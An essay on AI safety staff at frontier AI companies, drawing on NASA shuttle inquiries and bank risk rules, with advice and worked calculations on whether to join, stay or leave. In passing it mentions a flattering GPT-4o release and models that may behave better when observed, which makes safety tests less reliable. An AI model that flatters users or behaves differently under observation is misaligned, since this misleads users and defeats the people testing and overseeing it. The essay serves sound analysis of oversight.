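NASA had no shareholders and no competitor in the shuttle business, but it had a launch schedule. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Temperatures were forecast to fall below freezing overnight, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters. They had no experience of a launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius). NASA managers objected strongly. Thiokol's executives then conferred among themselves, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The executives withdrew the advice. A seal failed at launch, and all seven astronauts died.

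The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the discussion about whether to launch. At the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, the safety staff reported to the manager whose work they were supposed to check. The senior officials who approved the launch never heard that Thiokol's engineers had opposed it. The commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator.

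NASA created the office, but 17 years later it lost the shuttle Columbia. A piece of foam hit the shuttle's left wing during its launch in January 2003. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damage, and managers turned them down. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the shuttle programme was paying for the safety staff who were supposed to check it. Managers had also expected the engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe. Anthropic's old policy correctly placed the burden of proof for Claude Opus 4, requiring extra safeguards unless the company could rule out the danger.

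The board recommended an independent technical authority whose engineers would control the technical requirements and decide on every request for an exception. NASA headquarters would pay them, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA's reforms were tested in June 2006, when its chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until more of the foam had been redesigned. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right. He had at least heard the objection and taken public responsibility for rejecting it.

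### Ethics staff at technology companies

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues, 2023) studied people with jobs much closer to those of AI safety staff. It drew on interviews with about 25 people in the technology industry about making AI products more ethical. Companies had published ethical principles, but their employees struggled to turn these into changes to products. Other staff were working towards the next launch. Managers rewarded results they could measure, and ethical problems were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. Anyone who raised a problem therefore took a personal risk, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups.

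OpenAI's record is similar in some ways. It trusted good test scores over expert testers' unease when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, and it has repeatedly broken up or merged its safety teams. Staff who test for dangerous abilities have one advantage over the people interviewed, because executives have already agreed to take the thresholds in a safety framework seriously. The interviews are good evidence of what the work is like, but not of whether products would have been worse without it.

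### Four protections that recur

Four protections keep appearing in these cases. The person who finds a danger needs to report to someone other than the manager whose project the finding would delay, and needs the power to stop the work. That manager should not control the person's pay or career. An outside regulator should also be able to force the company to act.

Each safeguard is weak on its own. Boeing employees authorised to approve designs could refuse to do so, but many feared retaliation from their managers. NASA gave its safety staff a separate office but let the shuttle programme control their funding. The FAA had all the legal power it needed but sometimes deferred to Boeing. American bank regulators now require several protections at once. Under rules the Federal Reserve adopted in 2014, a large bank's chief risk officer must report to both the chief executive and the board's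 risk committee, and the bank must pay the officer in a way that supports an objective view of risk.

Frontier AI companies have some of these protections. A committee of OpenAI's board can halt a release, and staff on duty can stop a training run. But OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the experts who graded the company want it to end that power. The experts could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Pay protection is probably the weakest of the four. Many safety researchers own shares in the company they are supposed to restrain, and California's law protects them only if they report certain dangers to certain people.

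In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model days after it went on sale, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. But it used an export-control order, and no US agency has to certify a frontier model before release, whereas the FAA has to certify aircraft.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

The accident inquiries give a distorted picture even of their own industries. Because they follow accidents, they rarely cover launches that engineers prevented or the many warnings that turned out to be wrong. The bank studies are stronger evidence because they include banks that came through the crisis well.

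Banks, however, have a reason to listen to risk managers that applies less to AI companies. A bank loses its own money on a bad loan, and the banks with powerful risk officers were also more profitable. If a model helped somebody start an epidemic, most of the victims would have no connection with the company that built it. If a chief risk officer's job was to protect shareholders, an AI company could therefore give the officer every protection a bank provides and still take more risk than the public would accept.

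Independent engineers also need standards to enforce. The FAA has detailed requirements for aircraft, and NASA's engineers could check a rubber seal against its specification. David Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants, but he says the industry has not properly defined alignment. A safety officer with a veto would often have to base it on disputed tests. Unlike a seal, a model may also behave better when an engineer is watching, which could make those tests less reliable.

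Stopping a launch also achieves less in AI than in spaceflight. A shuttle on the ground endangers very few people, but an AI company may already be using a model it hasn't released. To give the same protection, a power to stop work would have to cover training and internal use too.

Aircraft makers also face competitive pressure, and Boeing developed the MAX in a hurry to catch up with Airbus. But the FAA could set the same conditions for every company that wanted to fly its aircraft in the United States. If an AI company gives its safety staff a separate reporting line, a veto and protected pay, its rivals can ignore these measures and release their models first. A regulator can bind the rivals too, at least within its own country.

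## Deciding whether to join, stay or leave

A researcher with a job offer from a frontier AI company can't wait for regulation that binds every company. In general, the researcher should accept a safety job there only if they can name a decision that the work would probably change, and should prefer an outside job that looks about as good. This is because some drawbacks of company jobs are hard to see in advance, as the work may speed the company up and the job may change the researcher's judgement. Before starting, the researcher should also write down what would be a reason to quit. People who already work at such a company can ask the same questions about their present job.

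80,000 Hours sums up its advice as "it's complicated". It warns people against jobs that mainly help the company succeed, such as sales, fundraising and building stronger models, unless they greatly trust the company's leaders. It is more hopeful about jobs aimed at preventing catastrophe, such as alignment research, writing safety frameworks and information security. It guesses that protecting a powerful model from theft does good even at an irresponsible company, but that handling the company's publicity does not.

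This advice has become more guarded. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours wrote that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce risk, but since August 2024 it has written "some". The older version, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance and security among the main advantages, and the difficulty of getting hired among the drawbacks. In the current summary, 80,000 Hours omits that advantage and warns instead that money and social pressure can cloud people's thinking, and that repeatedly checking whether one's job does harm is stressful. OpenAI's board crisis and the resignations of spring 2024 happened between the two versions. 80,000 Hours has not substantially rewritten the advice since, so it does not cover the break-ins, pauses and dismissals of 2026.

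80,000 Hours takes a more urgent tone in *What should you do next?*, a newer page for people already at these companies. It tells them that their expertise and influence "may disappear soon", presumably because AI is taking over more of the research. Its one example of influence from inside is a group of OpenAI employees whose concerns about the company's political activities led OpenAI to make clarifications and commitments. The other two examples, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jade Leung, had left OpenAI. Leung is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute.

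### What to settle before accepting

Applicants can't tell much from a job title about what the work will change. Two alignment researchers may do very different work, such as giving testers a way to detect hidden goals or making a coding agent finish more tasks. An applicant can ask who read the team's last three reports and what those people did next. Applicants can also check that the job offered is the one advertised, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies steering applicants for risk-reducing jobs towards other work.

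The applicant then needs to guess who would otherwise do the job. Useful clues are how long the post has been open and how many people on the shortlist have similar training and concerns.

The best alternative should be a job that the person could get. 80,000 Hours suggests government institutes, think tanks such as RAND, university groups, and evaluators such as METR, which Benton chose. Governments can't match the companies' pay, so they may find it harder to replace a strong applicant. But outside jobs are a poor fit for research that needs a lot of computing power. In an online discussion in 2026, someone who works at a training programme for safety researchers estimated that each attempt at the experiments they most wanted to see would cost tens of millions of dollars in rented chips, and expected many attempts.

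Before signing, while the company still has to win them over, applicants should also ask whether it can block what they publish, whether its exit agreements limit criticism, and what they may tell outside evaluators. They should get the answers in writing, as Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI over his contact with METR suggests. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of someone who still has a stake in an AI company, so being paid in shares can also close off some of the best alternative jobs.

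Last comes the list of reasons to quit. It guards against the self-serving reasoning that Zarkesh recognised only after he left Anthropic, because its author's income doesn't yet depend on the answer. Each entry should describe something that outsiders could agree had happened, for example:

- Leaders release a model despite a serious written finding from the researcher's team, and never answer it in writing.
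- The company weakens a safety rule shortly before the rule would have forced it to act.
- The researcher spends most of a three-month period on capabilities work.
- Managers reward better scores on alignment tests while ignoring clear signs that the model is misaligned.
- The company conceals an accident from the authorities or from an outside evaluator.

Anthropic would have met the second condition when it relaxed its security standard just before releasing Claude Opus 4, but its reason may have been sound. So when a condition on the list is met, the researcher should have a serious conversation about it before resigning. The researcher could promise to explain any decision to stay to a friend whose income doesn't depend on the company. 80,000 Hours also advises people to save enough money to be able to afford to leave.

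### Bengio's letter and a reply from inside OpenAI

Bengio addressed his letter of 8 October to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He writes that he does not judge the people who stay, and that they have "real reasons to continue", above all their access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it can conflict with the aim of releasing the next model. He doesn't expect enough regulation in time. He also rejects the claim that America must win the race against China, and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He concludes that people who truly put safety first should leave.

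Bengio is also recruiting them. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, which is a lot for a non-profit but only slightly more than Anthropic took in on an average day in the third quarter. Researchers who join would have far less computing power than they have now, though Bengio says he has a plan to raise billions more.

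Even if Bengio is right that safety staff aren't slowing the race enough, leaving might not slow it more. A tester who stops one dangerous release has done some good even if every rival carries on as before. Bengio's argument is much stronger against people who stay because they are resigned to the race. In a passage he quotes, Jacob Coxon described them to *Time* as accepting that the race is happening, concentrating on their work and trying to do their own part safely. They have probably not compared the job with anything else they could do.

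Some people made a more extreme argument for leaving. They hoped that without safety researchers the companies would have more small accidents, and that the public would then demand a pause. In an online discussion after the Hugging Face attack, a member of OpenAI's alignment team replied that people who make things worse now to make them better later usually succeed only in making them worse. The researcher also wrote that safety staff at OpenAI did not feel powerless and that every team had taken the attack as a warning, but didn't expect outsiders to take this on trust and hoped they would see it in what OpenAI did. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence for the researcher's account. Its dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public three days later, is evidence against that account unless the company can show that they did what it alleges.

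The same person did not claim that frontier companies are the best place for every safety researcher, and advised people to choose work with a measurable benefit within about a year. That advice is sensible for a tester, but it would rule out a lot of research on superintelligence, which may have no measurable benefit until it is needed.

### The pull towards working with the companies

Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, distinguishes two ways of influencing a company. People who play the inside game build trust with its staff and look for compromises, while those who play the outside game build public pressure and are willing to be adversaries. He thinks AI safety needs both, but that too many people play the inside game because their surroundings reward it.

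Money is part of what draws safety researchers to these companies. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is by far the field's largest funder. According to Douglas, it bought a seat on OpenAI's board with one of its largest grants and has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. Its former chief executive went to Anthropic, as did Carlsmith. Status and mentoring matter more to younger people. Douglas has the impression that they greatly value having a mentor at a frontier company, and he has heard of people who apply for safety fellowships mainly as a fast route to a job at one. Junior researchers then become cautious about criticising companies that might hire them.

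Much of this evidence is anecdotal, and it concerns where money and prestige have gone, not how much good one more campaigner would do. Pressure from outside has also grown. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke to more than 100 people who had gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI without human help). Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

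A person can use Douglas's argument without knowing the ideal balance between the two games. If an applicant's mentor, friends and likely funders would all congratulate them on joining Anthropic, but nobody would congratulate them on joining a campaign, they should trust their enthusiasm for Anthropic a little less.

### A tester and an alignment researcher

Suppose a tester has an offer from a company that has already cancelled a model because of a test result. The figures here are invented. The company plans one seriously flawed release a year, and the tester would raise the chance of finding the flaw by 10 percentage points compared with the next-best candidate. Leaders act on 60 percent of such findings. On average, the tester would prevent 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 bad releases a year, or about one every 17 years.

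An outside evaluator also wants to hire the tester to examine models from three similar companies. The evaluator gets less time with each model, so the tester would add only 3 percentage points at each company, and leaders act on 50 percent of what outsiders find. That would prevent 3 × 0.03 × 0.50 = 0.045 bad releases a year, so the company job is better.

The answer reverses if the company's leaders act on fewer than 45 percent of findings. One well-known cancellation isn't enough to rule that out, but a tester who joins can count how many findings the leaders act on. The answer also reverses if the outside evaluator gets better access. With access like that of Anthropic's own employees, which METR's team received in October, a tester at the evaluator might add 5 points at each company and prevent 0.075 bad releases a year. If most of the danger comes from internal use, neither job helps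 much unless the tester sees the models before the company's staff begin to rely on them.

Now suppose an alignment researcher at the same company trains agents to follow long instructions more reliably. Customers want this, so product managers adopt every improvement. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* objects to such work because alignment methods can help a company turn general-purpose systems into products. It adds that research on dangerous abilities can inspire others to develop those abilities. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall even when it speeds up the field, but says people disagree strongly about which research has that effect.

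If a researcher's methods make each release 2 percent less dangerous but allow 3 percent more releases, total risk rises by about 1 percent (0.98 × 1.03 ≈ 1.009), and the researcher should find other work. That may be possible without changing employers, because some safety work, such as detecting lies that customers would never notice or keeping secure records of what internal models do, adds much less to sales.

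A binding limit on the speed of AI development would reverse this answer, because the company could no longer use better methods to make extra releases, leaving only the 2 percent reduction. The researcher might also do more good than harm by publishing a method that a careless rival adopts and would not have developed itself. If the company's product engineers would have invented the same method a few months later, the researcher does little good or harm, and almost any useful job elsewhere would be better.

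### When many people face the same choice

These calculations assume that everyone else stays. If all of a company's safety staff left together, the company would lose the people who run its tests and write its risk reports. California requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so the company would have to delay releases, find other testers or openly change that framework. It might also give more of the testing to AI models. The delay would last only until the company found replacements, who would know less than the people they replaced. Another participant in the online discussion thought threats to quit would stop being effective within three months to two years, as companies stopped needing more employees.

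An appeal like Bengio's is more likely to persuade some people than all of them, probably the most worried ones. Suppose a company has a rule like OpenAI's, under which staff on duty must pause a training run unless they can quickly dismiss an alarm. Three people are on duty at a time, chosen at random from 30. Ten of the 30 would insist on a pause when the evidence is ambiguous, and at least one of them is on duty in 72 percent of shifts. If six of the ten resign, and their replacements tend to let an expensive run continue when the evidence is ambiguous, that figure falls to 36 percent. Outsiders would notice no change, because the roster still has 30 people. In a job like this, the people with the strongest reasons to leave may also be the ones most needed.

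Staff can avoid much of this loss if they make a public demand before they leave, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. Safety staff could ask for something the company can grant by itself, such as a record of every serious warning and what leaders did about it, which an outside evaluator could inspect. They could promise to resign together on a fixed date if the company refuses, with the promise binding only if, say, 40 of the 60 people on the team sign. If the company agrees, the staff stay and have more influence than before. Otherwise, the public learns exactly what the company refused.

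A ban on recursive self-improvement would be harder to win this way, because each company would expect its rivals to carry on. Staff at several companies, including capabilities researchers, would have to demand it at the same time. Someone who has decided to quit should therefore sound out a few trusted colleagues first, as long as waiting for them doesn't become one more reason to stay.
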